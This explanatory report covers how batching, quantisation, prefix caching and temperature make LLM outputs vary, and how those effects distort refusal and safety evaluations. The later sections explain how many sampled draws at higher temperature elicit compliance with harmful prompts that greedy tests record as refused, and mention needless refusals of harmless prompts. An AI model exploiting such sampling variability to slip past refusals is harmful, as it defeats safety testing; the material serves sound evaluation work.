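When a server quantises activations to INT8, it can divide the largest absolute value by 127 to get the scale. Suppose it uses one scale for the whole pass and one of a request's activations is 0.72. The table shows what the server stores for that value when the request runs alone and when it runs alongside another request with larger activations.

| | Largest value in the pass | Scale | 0.72 ÷ scale | Stored integer | Value read back |
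|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.35 | 0.05 | 14.4 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Beside the neighbour | 63.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.50 |

The error grows from 0.02 to 0.22, and the server now stores every value smaller than 0.25 as zero. A neighbour whose largest value was 5 would have made no difference, because the request's own 6.35 would still have set the scale. Unlike with a change in summation order, the contents of the other requests matter as well as their number, so a safety test run among harmless prompts might not reproduce what happens among other prompts.

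FP8 is less sensitive to a shared scale because its steps are smaller for smaller values. The largest value in the FP8 variant with 4 exponent bits is 448. If the server scales the largest activation to 448, it reads 0.72 back as about 0.74 when the request runs alone and about 0.71 beside the neighbour. The neighbour changes the result by 4% instead of 29%.

Shared scales exist in current engines. vLLM's *Online Quantization* lists an FP8 option with one scale for a layer's whole activation tensor, which holds the tokens of every request in the pass. In another engine, Modular's function *quantize_fp8_kernel_per_tensor* likewise finds the largest value over all rows. Neither page reports how often sharing a scale changes an answer.

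A per-token scale avoids the problem by giving each row its own scale, so the neighbour's 63.5 affects only the neighbour's row. It can also be faster. cppcheatsheet's *CUDA Quantization* explains that a scale for the whole tensor needs two passes over the data, because the GPU must find the overall maximum before quantising. vLLM's INT8 scheme uses per-token scales, so the example in the table can't occur there. Its FP8 options with one scale for every 32 or 128 activations also avoid the problem, because each block lies within a single token's row.

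The activation scales vLLM uses depend on the GPU as well as the selected option. On Nvidia's Ada and Hopper generations, vLLM uses per-token scales in many layers even when the operator selects the per-tensor option, because per-token scales perform better. According to an older version of vLLM's documentation, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, runs FP8 models with 16-bit activations, so it uses no activation scales. A tester with an A100 and an operator with a newer GPU could therefore load the same FP8 model but differ in how much other requests in the batch can affect their results.

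An operator can also fix the scale in advance using sample text. In vLLM's *input quant fp8* code, a fixed scale always covers the whole tensor, but it doesn't change with the batch. However, the server has to clip any activation that exceeds the range estimated from the sample text.

### Exact sums between inexact steps

With per-token scales, part of an INT8 matrix multiplication no longer depends on the order of additions. For one token and one output, the server computes

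y = s · t · (q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + q_K w_K)

where s is the token's scale, t is the scale of that channel of weights, and each q and w is a whole number between −127 and 127. The product of two such numbers is at most 16,129. With 4,096 terms, the sum is at most about 66 million, while a 32-bit integer can hold about 2.1 billion. The server never has to round the sum, so any order of additions gives the same result.

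The server still rounds before and after the sum, when it computes s, converts activations to whole numbers, and turns the result back into a 16-bit number. RMSNorm and attention usually work on floating-point numbers, so they can still pass on small differences that depend on the batch. Schemes with a separate scale for each block of weights also lose some exactness. With the 32-weight blocks of Q8_0, a sum of 4,096 products splits into 128 exact partial sums, which the kernel then has to add in floating point.

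Converting activations to integers can also enlarge a difference that arose earlier. With a scale of 0.05, the server stores 0.7249 as 14 and 0.7251 as 15, and reads them back as 0.70 and 0.75, so a gap of 0.0002 becomes 0.05. Only about 1 in 250 gaps of that size crosses a rounding boundary. The rest disappear because both values round to the same integer.

These rare jumps can outweigh the differences that rounding removes. If a change of batch shifts each of 4,096 activations by 0.0002 in a random direction, and every weight is 1, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. Without 8-bit rounding, the sum typically moves by 0.0002 × √4,096, or about 0.013. With 8-bit rounding in steps of 0.05, about 16 activations jump by a full step, and the sum typically moves by 0.05 × √16, or about 0.20. Real errors are less regular, but the example shows how 8-bit activations could make a model more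 sensitive to its batch even when its integer sums are exact.

### Prefix reuse, measured in four weight formats

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how quantisation changes the effect of prefix reuse. Reusing a prefix changes how many tokens the server computes in one pass, and therefore which kernels it uses. If the server keeps the cache from the previous turn, it reuses the keys and values of its earlier answer, which it computed one token at a time during decoding. If it recomputes the whole conversation, it processes those tokens in large groups during prefill.

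The main test used 80 multi-turn episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by calling software tools in a simulated environment. An episode took about ten requests, each resending the whole conversation so far. Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so the batch size was always 1. The KV cache stayed in 16 bits throughout. For each episode, Patodiya compared a run with prefix reuse to a run without it in the same weight format, and counted the episode as divergent if the runs differed in any prompt or output token or in the number of requests.

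With prefix reuse off, repeated runs gave identical tokens and reported probabilities in all ten combinations of engine, model and weight format, over 277,280 tokens. With prefix reuse on, between 36% and 91% of episodes diverged from the run without reuse, depending on the combination. The first difference typically came in one of the first few requests of an episode, so it could affect several later ones.

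To compare weight formats, Patodiya ran Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp with the episodes in ten random orders. The table gives the average share of episodes that diverged in each format, and the results of a separate test on 200 school maths problems. The margins come from another run in the benchmark's original order.

| Weights | Divergent episodes | Positions with a margin below 0.1 | Median change in the margin | Divergent maths answers |
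|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 37.4% | 0.6% | 0.028 | 3.5% |
| Q8_0 | 59.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 44.5% |
| Q4_K_M | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.16 | 41.5% |
| Q3_K_M | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.14 | 48.0% |

The gap of 45 points between F16 and Q4_K_M has a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 56 points. All three quantised formats diverged more than F16 in all ten orders. Q3_K_M diverged slightly less than Q4_K_M despite using fewer bits, though this difference could be due to the choice of episodes. Llama-3.1-8B showed a smaller rise in divergence on llama.cpp, from 55% at Q8_0 to 70% at Q4_K_M, in a single run of each format.

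Patodiya tested only BF16 models on vLLM, where prefix reuse changed 62.5% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect therefore isn't limited to llama.cpp, but the study can't show whether quantisation increases it on vLLM.

### The cache also depends on earlier requests

Prefix reuse makes the answer depend on what the server has handled before. llama.cpp has a second store, on by default, that keeps whole conversations in ordinary memory and searches them for the one most similar to a new prompt. When Patodiya ran the same 80 episodes twice in a row on one server with this store on, 31 changed between runs. With it off, only one changed. Running the episodes in five other orders with the store on changed 20% to 29% of them. The comparison of weight formats was run with the store off.

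The server's output was repeatable given both the prompt and the contents of the cache, but not given the prompt alone. When Patodiya overwrote the cache with a fixed prompt before each episode, the model produced identical tokens regardless of the order of the episodes. Runs that reused the cache still differed from runs that didn't, on 40% of episodes at F16 and 80% at Q4_K_M. A client can't choose what the cache contains, and at most learns how many tokens the server reused.

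Turning off prefix reuse would remove this source of variation, but it would slow down long conversations. With Qwen2.5-7B at Q4_K_M, the mean time per request was 0.29 seconds with llama.cpp's default caching and 0.87 seconds when the server recomputed every prompt.

### Larger disturbances, not more near ties

Quantisation could have increased divergence by making near ties more common or by making the disturbance from prefix reuse larger. Patodiya recorded the five most probable tokens at every position to distinguish these effects. The share of positions with a margin below 0.1 was only about 1.2 times as high at Q3_K_M as at F16, and the data are compatible with no increase. The average change in the margin from prefix reuse was 4.9 times as large at Q3_K_M as at F16.

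A larger disturbance can change tokens with larger margins. At Q4_K_M, prefix reuse changed the token at 22 of 90 positions with margins between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 4 of 629 with margins between 1 and 3. It changed none of the 8,038 tokens with margins above 3.

The larger disturbance might have come from the rounded weights or from the kernels that multiply them. To find out which, Patodiya converted the Q4_K_M weights back into a 16-bit file. This kept the rounded values almost exactly but made llama.cpp use its ordinary 16-bit kernels. The results over four orders of the episodes were as follows.

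| Weights and kernels | Divergent episodes | Median change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| F16 weights, 16-bit kernels | 37.5% | 0.028 |
| Q4_K_M weights, quantised kernels | 81.9% | 0.16 |
| Q4_K_M weights converted to 16 bits, 16-bit kernels | 33.4% | 0.027 |

The extra divergence disappeared with the 16-bit kernels. The difference between the converted model and F16 has a confidence interval from −18 to +10 points, so the rounded weights may still have some effect, but it would be much smaller than the 48-point difference between the two ways of running the same Q4_K_M weights. Patodiya ran this control for only one model in one format. Within those limits, it is good evidence that this kind of divergence depends more on how an engine computes with 4-bit weights than on the precision lost in rounding them.

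The control doesn't identify which part of the quantised calculation is responsible. On the RTX 4090 that Patodiya used, llama.cpp has one quantised kernel for up to eight tokens and another for more, so decoding one token at a time and recomputing a long prompt use different kernels. Both kernels round the activations to 8 bits, which could enlarge differences in the way described above. llama.cpp also switches between 16-bit kernels depending on the number of tokens, but those kernels don't do this rounding. A shared scale can't be the cause, because only one request was running and each 8-bit block belongs to a single token.

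### Many changed answers, little change in accuracy

Patodiya used the maths problems to test whether prefix reuse changes how often a model is right. The tool-use episodes were too hard for this, since the models completed between 1% and 19% of them, compared with a score of about 90% on the maths problems. The server answered each problem four times, twice with reuse and twice without. The two answers with reuse always matched each other, as did the two without.

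Patodiya made 1,300 comparisons across five combinations of model and format, one of which had 500 problems. Prefix reuse changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of them (1.5%), turning 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. The net shift was +0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +1.15, so Patodiya detected no net change in accuracy, even though more than 40% of the answers from quantised models differed in at least one token. An earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu, which Patodiya discusses, reported a consistent bias from caching in FP16, but it used other models and problems and didn't check that each method gave the same results when repeated.

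The experiment's first automatic scorer accepted only the answer format that the prompt had asked for. It marked between 13% and 37% of the answers without reuse as wrong for their formatting alone, and it made the number of changes in correctness look about four times as large as it was. In tests of refusal, a pattern matcher that looks for set phrases could inflate churn in the same way.

### From prefix reuse to batch size

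Patodiya's results make it plausible that quantised models are also more sensitive to batch size, at least on llama.cpp. Prefix reuse and batching both change how many tokens the server computes in one pass, and the engine chooses its kernels by that number. But Patodiya never varied the batch size, and all the quantised results come from one engine. The study also compared two extremes, computing tokens one at a time and computing long stretches of a conversation together. Going from a batch of 1 to a batch of 8 is a much smaller change, and on the same GPU it would not cross the threshold between the two quantised kernels.

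Other studies cover parts of the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* varied the batch size but tested no quantised formats. Du and colleagues varied the batch size while comparing BF16 with FP16. They tried a repair that recomputes the step from the model's final layer to the logits in FP32 whenever the margin is below 0.001. The repair raised the share of answers that matched between the two formats by 17 percentage points at a batch size of 1, but did not raise it at a batch size of 8. When they compared BF16 with a model that used FP8 in every linear layer, the repair raised the share of matching answers by only 1 point.

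In both cases, the differences had apparently arisen in earlier layers, where this repair can't correct them. This suggests batching and low precision both disturb the whole calculation, not just the final choice between two tokens. However, Du and colleagues compared number formats at a given batch size, so their results don't show how often batching changes tokens in a quantised model.

No study appears to have directly measured how token changes vary with both batch size and weight bit width. A test on llama.cpp could run the same prompts at batch sizes of 1, 8, 9 and 32 in each weight format, and compare every answer with the one produced at a batch size of 1 in the same format. If the kernel changes above a batch size of 8, as on Patodiya's GPU, a sharp rise in divergence from 8 to 9 in the quantised formats would point to that change as the cause. If those formats already diverged more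 than F16 at a batch size of 8, the 8-bit rounding of activations would be the more likely cause.

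## Making results independent of the batch, and what it costs

Several methods reduce or remove the effect of batch size without running one request at a time. Batch-invariant kernels always add a request's numbers in the same order. LLM-42 lets the order vary, then checks the tokens and repairs any that changed. LayerCast calculates in FP32, so that a different order rarely changes a token. All these methods slow the server down, and most tests of them used unquantised models.

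### One order of additions for every batch

For RMSNorm, Thinking Machines Lab gives each token's vector to a single core. If there are more vectors than cores, each core works through several in turn, and the order of operations within each vector stays the same. If there are fewer, the kernel leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting the vectors. The lab considers this acceptable because a small batch runs quickly anyway. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's kernel was up to 50% slower than SGLang's default. A simpler batch-invariant version, which SGLang used, was up to seven times slower than the default.

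The simplest way to make matrix multiplication independent of the batch is to use one tile size and one tensor-core instruction for all inputs, and never use split-K. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel, which works this way, was about 20% slower than Nvidia's cuBLAS library. The loss was large at very small batch sizes, where most of each tile is empty. When Gond and colleagues tested the kernel on an H100 GPU with a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below the 527 trillion that cuBLAS reached. Part of this gap exists because the kernel doesn't yet use some of the H100's newer hardware features.

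Attention is harder, because a kernel that never splits a long KV cache can be slow on a single request. The solution is to fix the size of each split instead of the number of splits. With a fixed size of 256 tokens, the kernel always divides a cache of 1,000 tokens into three splits of 256 and one of 232. It therefore can't choose the number of splits that would best occupy the GPU. The server also has to write new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel handles cached and new tokens in the same way.

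The scheduler must also avoid dividing a prompt in the middle of a split. In the earlier example of two 6,000-token prompts, SGLang's first pass normally includes 2,192 tokens of the second prompt. In deterministic mode, with splits of 2,048 tokens, the pass includes only 2,048, leaving capacity for 144 tokens unused.

### vLLM's batch-invariant mode

An operator turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting the variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1 before starting the server. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta. It runs on Nvidia GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards, on three generations of AMD's Instinct accelerators, and on Intel GPUs that support Triton, a language for writing kernels. If a model is split across several GPUs, vLLM also fixes the order in which it adds their partial results.

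The developers list the models on which they have tested the mode, which range from 0.3 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, with several hundred billion. Only three names on the list indicate a quantised version: Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with 4-bit AWQ weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in FP8. DeepSeek and OpenAI published some of the other listed models in FP8 or 4-bit formats, but the list doesn't show which format the developers tested. The list includes no GPTQ, INT8 or GGUF versions, and no tests with a quantised KV cache. According to vLLM, other models may also work, so an operator who uses one of these formats would have to test it.

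Batch invariance may also remove much of the speed advantage of 4-bit weights. YM2132's repair for AWQ models, described above, unpacks each weight matrix to 16 bits before multiplying. For a model of 3 billion parameters, one decode pass would read 1.5 gigabytes of packed weights, write 6 gigabytes of unpacked ones, and read those 6 gigabytes again. The total is 13.5 gigabytes, compared with 6 for the unquantised model. This count is rough because the GPU's on-chip cache may hold part of the unpacked copy, but it suggests the quantised model could run more slowly than the original at small batch sizes. vLLM gives no measurements of the slowdown from its batch-invariant mode in any format. Its tuned tile sizes for recent Nvidia GPUs cover only unquantised BF16 layers.

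If requests to a model with quantised activations share an activation scale, the server would have to switch to per-token scales or scales set in advance, as well as fix the order of additions, to make results independent of the batch.

### SGLang's deterministic mode

SGLang added a similar mode in September 2025. It works with three attention libraries: FlashInfer, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton. LMSYS reported at the time that prefix reuse worked only with FlashAttention 3. The mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two GPUs.

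LMSYS tested deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B, using prompts that began with the same long text and ran in randomly formed batches. When the shared text was 2,048 tokens long, 50 trials in normal mode produced between 10 and 18 distinct outputs, depending on the attention library. In deterministic mode, all the trials with each library produced the same output.

The mode can also repeat an answer at temperatures above 0, if the client supplies a seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices. For each possible next token, the server computes

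(logit / T) + g, where g = −ln(−ln u)

and chooses the token with the highest total. Here T is the temperature and u is a random number between 0 and 1. This method, known as Gumbel sampling, gives each token the same chance as ordinary sampling. SGLang calculates the random numbers from the seed, so they don't depend on the batch.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0 and the temperature is 1, so the first token has a 73% chance of being chosen. If the seed gives u = 0.5 for the first and u = 0.9 for the second, the totals of logit and noise are 2.37 and 3.25, and the server chooses the second token. It will make the same choice whenever the same request arrives with the same seed, provided the batch does not affect the logits. If it does, a change of batch could reverse two nearly equal totals.

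### How much slower the server becomes

The table shows how much longer servers took to do the same work with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues reported a loss of throughput, which the table converts into extra time.

| Test | Model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | One GPU | 62% |
| LMSYS, September 2025, FlashInfer | Qwen3-8B | H200 | 24% to 46% |
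| LMSYS, September 2025, FlashAttention 3 | Qwen3-8B | H200 | 27% to 36% |
| LMSYS, September 2025, Triton | Qwen3-8B | H200 | 45% to 55% |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B | H100 | 32% to 56% |

Users can face a longer delay than these figures suggest, because requests queue up when the server is slower. Gond and colleagues sent requests to SGLang at a steady average rate. At 12 requests per second, the median time to complete an answer rose from 2.15 seconds in normal mode to 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

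The slowdown also affects users who don't need deterministic answers, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels if any request in it needs one. In another test, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate fell to 415.

### Checking tokens after they are generated

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this problem. It keeps the ordinary kernels and does extra work only for requests that require a deterministic answer. It relies on two facts from earlier sections: changing the batch rarely changes a token, and most kernels add numbers in the same order for inputs of the same shape.

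Suppose LLM-42 checks four tokens at a time. It first runs prefill separately from other users' prompts, so the first token of the answer is always the same. It then decodes three more tokens in the ordinary batch. Next, it runs the model over all four tokens in a single fixed-shape pass, which gives a repeatable choice for the token after each one.

If the three decoded tokens match those from the checking pass, the server sends them to the user, along with a fourth that the pass produced. If the second decoded token differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the one from the checking pass, and discards the third. Decoding continues from there. In either case, the server replaces the keys and values from decoding with those from the checking pass, since small differences could change a later token. Every check adds at least one new token, so generation always moves forward.

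Checking is fast because the model processes many tokens at once, as it does in prefill. A longer window takes less time per token but wastes more work when a token differs. The server had to generate 6.8% more tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% more with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

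In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second when one request needed a deterministic answer, compared with 931 in normal mode. When every request needed one, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the eighth.

The prototype has some drawbacks that these throughput figures don't show. Each checking pass briefly stops all other requests, and a user sees new tokens only after the check. LLM-42 also can't reuse a prefix from an earlier turn, which would add a lot of computation in long conversations. Gond and colleagues report no tests with quantised models. The method should work with 4-bit weights if their kernels depend only on the shape of the input. It would fail if tokens shared an activation scale, because the checking pass contains tokens from several requests.

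### Calculating in FP32

LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues proposed, makes the differences between batches much smaller without fixing the order of additions. It stores the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16, makes a temporary FP32 copy of each layer's weights just before the matrix multiplication that uses them, and does all the calculations in FP32. Only one layer needs a copy at a time, so LayerCast uses 34% less memory than a server that keeps everything in FP32.

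Yuan and colleagues tested it on the DeepSeek model whose scores had varied so much in BF16. With each of the same six combinations of batch size and GPU count, the model solved 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems. On MATH500 it solved 433 or 434 of 500, compared with between 427 and 443 in BF16. The model's output differed across the combinations for fewer than 3.4% of problems.

However, LayerCast isn't batch-invariant. Cooper and colleagues compared the output of single matrix multiplications and found that a request's result changed at every batch size they tested above 1 on the A100 and H100. The changes were so small that the tokens nearly always stayed the same. Across three models and three types of GPU, at most 0.5% of the problems in any test received different tokens.

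More precision can't reduce the share of changed tokens to zero. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions had a logit margin below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. In this range, the share of positions below a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin, so making the numerical errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

LayerCast can also be very slow. Yuan and colleagues wrote that FP32 doubles the running time compared with BF16, but later measurements showed much larger slowdowns. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports how long Qwen3-14B took to generate each token. The last row shows their own method, HEAL.

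| Method | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 108 ms | 42 ms | 55 ms |
| LayerCast | 1,332 ms | 547 ms | 243 ms |
| HEAL | 236 ms | 92 ms | 117 ms |

LayerCast took 13 times as long as BF16 on the H100, mainly because that GPU's tensor cores multiply BF16 numbers about 15 times as fast as its other units multiply FP32 numbers. Calculating attention in FP32 also doubles the KV cache. The cache for a 2,000-token conversation in the earlier example would grow from about 230 to 460 megabytes, so the same memory would hold half as many such conversations.

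HEAL gets most of the benefit of FP32 while using the tensor cores. It splits each activation into two FP16 numbers, a main part and a small remainder, and multiplies both by the weights. It stores keys and values as 16-bit integers, so the cache doesn't grow. Zhu and colleagues compared its answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions with those from an FP32 server. Across five models, 0.06% to 0.10% of HEAL's answers differed, compared with 8% to 17% of BF16's.

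Cooper and colleagues developed ReproFuse, which combines FP32 with a fixed order of additions. Its kernels read the BF16 weights and convert them to FP32 inside the GPU's cores, so the server doesn't write an FP32 copy to memory. It was between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. During decoding, the linear layers produced identical results for a request at every tested batch size up to 64, and the same input gave the same bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Attention still used ordinary kernels, which caused a different token in the output for one of about 1,300 maths test problems on the H100.

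### Cost, memory and quantised models

| Method | Same tokens at every batch size? | Time compared with ordinary 16-bit serving | Memory | Quantised models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 16-bit cache | Two AWQ models and one FP8 model in vLLM |
| LLM-42 | Yes | Depends on the share of deterministic requests | 16-bit cache | None reported |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | 4.2 to 13.1 times per token | 32-bit cache | None reported |
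| HEAL | Nearly always | 1.7 to 2.2 times per token | 16-bit cache | None in the main tests |

The FP32 methods suit operators who serve 4-bit weights because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, weight-only quantisation adds no new rounding while the server is running. The errors in the weights are already fixed. LayerCast could in principle unpack 4-bit weights to FP32 instead of converting them from BF16. Patodiya's test on llama.cpp also suggests this would work, since the 4-bit model's extra sensitivity disappeared when it ran on 16-bit kernels. The FP32 methods are a poor fit for W8A8 models, which get much of their speed from 8-bit multiplication that a server calculating in FP32 would have to give up.

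### What batch invariance leaves unchanged

A batch-invariant server gives the same answer at every batch size, whether or not that answer is correct or safe. In one test, batch invariance stopped the model from switching between refusing and complying when the batch size changed. But if a model on such a server complies with a harmful prompt at one batch size, it will comply at all of them.

The answer may also differ from an ordinary server's answer at a batch size of 1, because the two use different kernels. A developer who tests refusals on ordinary kernels therefore can't assume that each prompt will keep its label when an operator turns the mode on, and the new labels could be better or worse.

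Batch-invariant kernels round their results as ordinary ones do. Their fixed order of additions makes the rounding errors repeatable but doesn't bring the total closer to the exact sum. With these kernels, BF16 answers would probably still differ from FP32 answers about as often as Zhu and colleagues found.

Batch invariance does not change the effect of temperature. A client can repeat a random draw by fixing the seed, but other seeds give other draws. If a model complies with a harmful prompt in 2% of draws at a temperature of 0.7, it will still comply for about 2% of seeds on a batch-invariant server.

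Thinking Machines Lab notes that results may also change with a different type of GPU or version of PyTorch, the library that runs its kernels, so the guarantee applies only while both stay the same. Tensor cores in different GPU generations round differently inside a single instruction, so batch-invariant BF16 kernels can produce different bits on an A100 and an H100 even if they use the same tiles. A software update that changes the tile or split size can also change the bits on a single GPU.

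Finally, the server may change the prompt. The chat template for Llama-3.2-3B inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, outputs for up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs for this reason alone. They had to set a fixed date to measure the hardware's effect.

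## How temperature changes the output and the safety score

A batch-invariant server removes the effect of batch size, but at any temperature above 0 it still chooses each token partly at random. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, while lowering it makes the choice between two nearly tied tokens more sensitive to small numerical errors. Studies have found conflicting results on whether raising the temperature makes models comply with more harmful requests.

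### From logits to probabilities

If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the server draws token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If only two tokens are plausible, the higher-scoring one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the logit margin between them. Only the ratio m/T matters, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the margin.

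As T approaches 0, m/T grows without limit and the probability of the top token approaches 100%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the server uses greedy decoding instead. As T becomes very large, all tokens approach the same probability.

A fixed seed repeats the same draw, so a test with one seed can miss answers that other seeds would produce. Greedy decoding does not sample, so the seed should have no effect on it.

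### Near ties and clear preferences

Suppose token A leads token B by 0.02. In a batch of a different size, a rounding difference makes A trail by 0.01. The table shows the probability of A in both cases. The last column shows the probability of B at another position in the text, where A leads by 4.

| Temperature | A, leading by 0.02 | A, trailing by 0.01 | Change in A | B, when A leads by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
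| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0% |
| 0.1 | 54.98% | 47.50% | 7.5 points | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 51.00% | 49.50% | 1.5 points | 0.03% |
| 1 | 50.50% | 49.75% | 0.75 points | 1.8% |
| 2 | 50.25% | 49.88% | 0.4 points | 11.9% |

At the near tie, the numerical error changes the greedy token, but at temperature 1 it moves the probability by less than a percentage point. At temperature T, the earlier estimate of p(1 − p)d for the effect of a small change d in the margin becomes p(1 − p)d/T. At a near tie, p is close to 1/2 and the effect is about d/(4T), so it is ten times as large at temperature 0.1 as at temperature 1.

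No such error could overturn a margin of 4, so greedy decoding always picks A in that case, whatever the batch size. Sampling at temperature 1 still picks B in 1.8% of draws. Low temperature therefore magnifies numerical differences at near ties, while high temperature makes less likely tokens more likely to be picked. If A begins a refusal and B begins a compliant answer, a test at temperature 0 would record a refusal every time and miss the 1.8% of draws at temperature 1 that begin with B.

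### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p can remove unlikely tokens before the draw. With k = 1, top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding. Temperature affects top-p because it changes how many tokens it takes to reach the threshold.

In the example with a margin of 4, A has a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1. With top-p at 0.95, A reaches the threshold alone, so B can never appear. If the server applies the temperature before top-p, B becomes possible above a temperature of about 1.36. At temperature 1.5, A's probability falls to 93.5%, so the server keeps both tokens and chooses B in 6.5% of draws. A tester who samples only at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95 would never see B, however many answers they drew.

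The threshold also lets small numerical errors matter at high temperatures. If a change of batch lowers A's probability from 95.01% to 94.99%, B's chance jumps from zero to about 5%.

A fixed top-p threshold can still let through too many tokens. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9 in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Their detector flagged 70.5% of the answers as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. A high temperature spreads probability over a large part of the vocabulary, so the tokens that make up the top 90% include many that make no sense in context. They replaced top-p with a method that adapts the cut-off to the model's probabilities.

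### Many draws from one prompt

If a prompt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer in one draw, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose token B in the earlier example always leads to a harmful answer and token A never does. At temperature 1, the probability p of sampling B is 1.8%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is 17% in ten draws and 84% in 100. At temperature 0.5, the chance in 100 draws is only about 3%. At temperature 0, repeating the request gives the same answer unless the numerical conditions change.

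Howard and colleagues measured this for seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at each of three temperatures. The table shows the share of those prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
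| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The share rises with temperature in every model. It does not measure the rate of harmful output, because the test included harmless prompts that a model had refused needlessly, and a response that isn't a refusal can still contain no harmful help.

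The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using a test set's average for p can give the wrong result. Suppose a model never complies with 98 of 100 prompts and complies half the time with the other two. The average compliance rate is 1%. With that value for p, the formula predicts at least one compliant answer in ten draws for 9.6% of prompts, but the true figure is 2%.

Real results seem similarly uneven. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers from each of four models to each of 876 harmful requests. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, only 454 produced any compliant answer. Among those 454, the median expected number of draws before the first compliant answer was 2.

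### More changed labels, but not more compliance

Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, in batches of 32 on vLLM, with top-p and top-k turned off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows how often a request's five answers at the same temperature did not all get the same label.

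| Temperature | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 12.6% |

The average rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, but full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request. Raising the temperature made the label of a single answer less predictable, but it didn't raise the overall rate of compliance.

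Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 answers, 24.9% of requests received more than one label. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share fell to 11.4%.

Larsen recommends drawing more answers per request at higher temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the most common label among five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Drawing three answers raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. The most common label is a reasonable guide to typical behaviour, but it hides rare failures, because a request with three refusals and two compliant answers counts as refused. A test meant to put an upper bound on harmful output should count every compliant answer.

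### Repeat runs at temperature 0

Some of the changes at temperature 0 in Larsen's table come from numerical differences between runs, and none can come from the seed. All five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 17.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B.

The judge caused some of the other label changes. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could give the same text different labels. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical answers to 154 requests, but Haiku gave mixed labels to 9 of these. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 changed labels. Both the judge's sampling temperature and the tested model's can affect a safety score.

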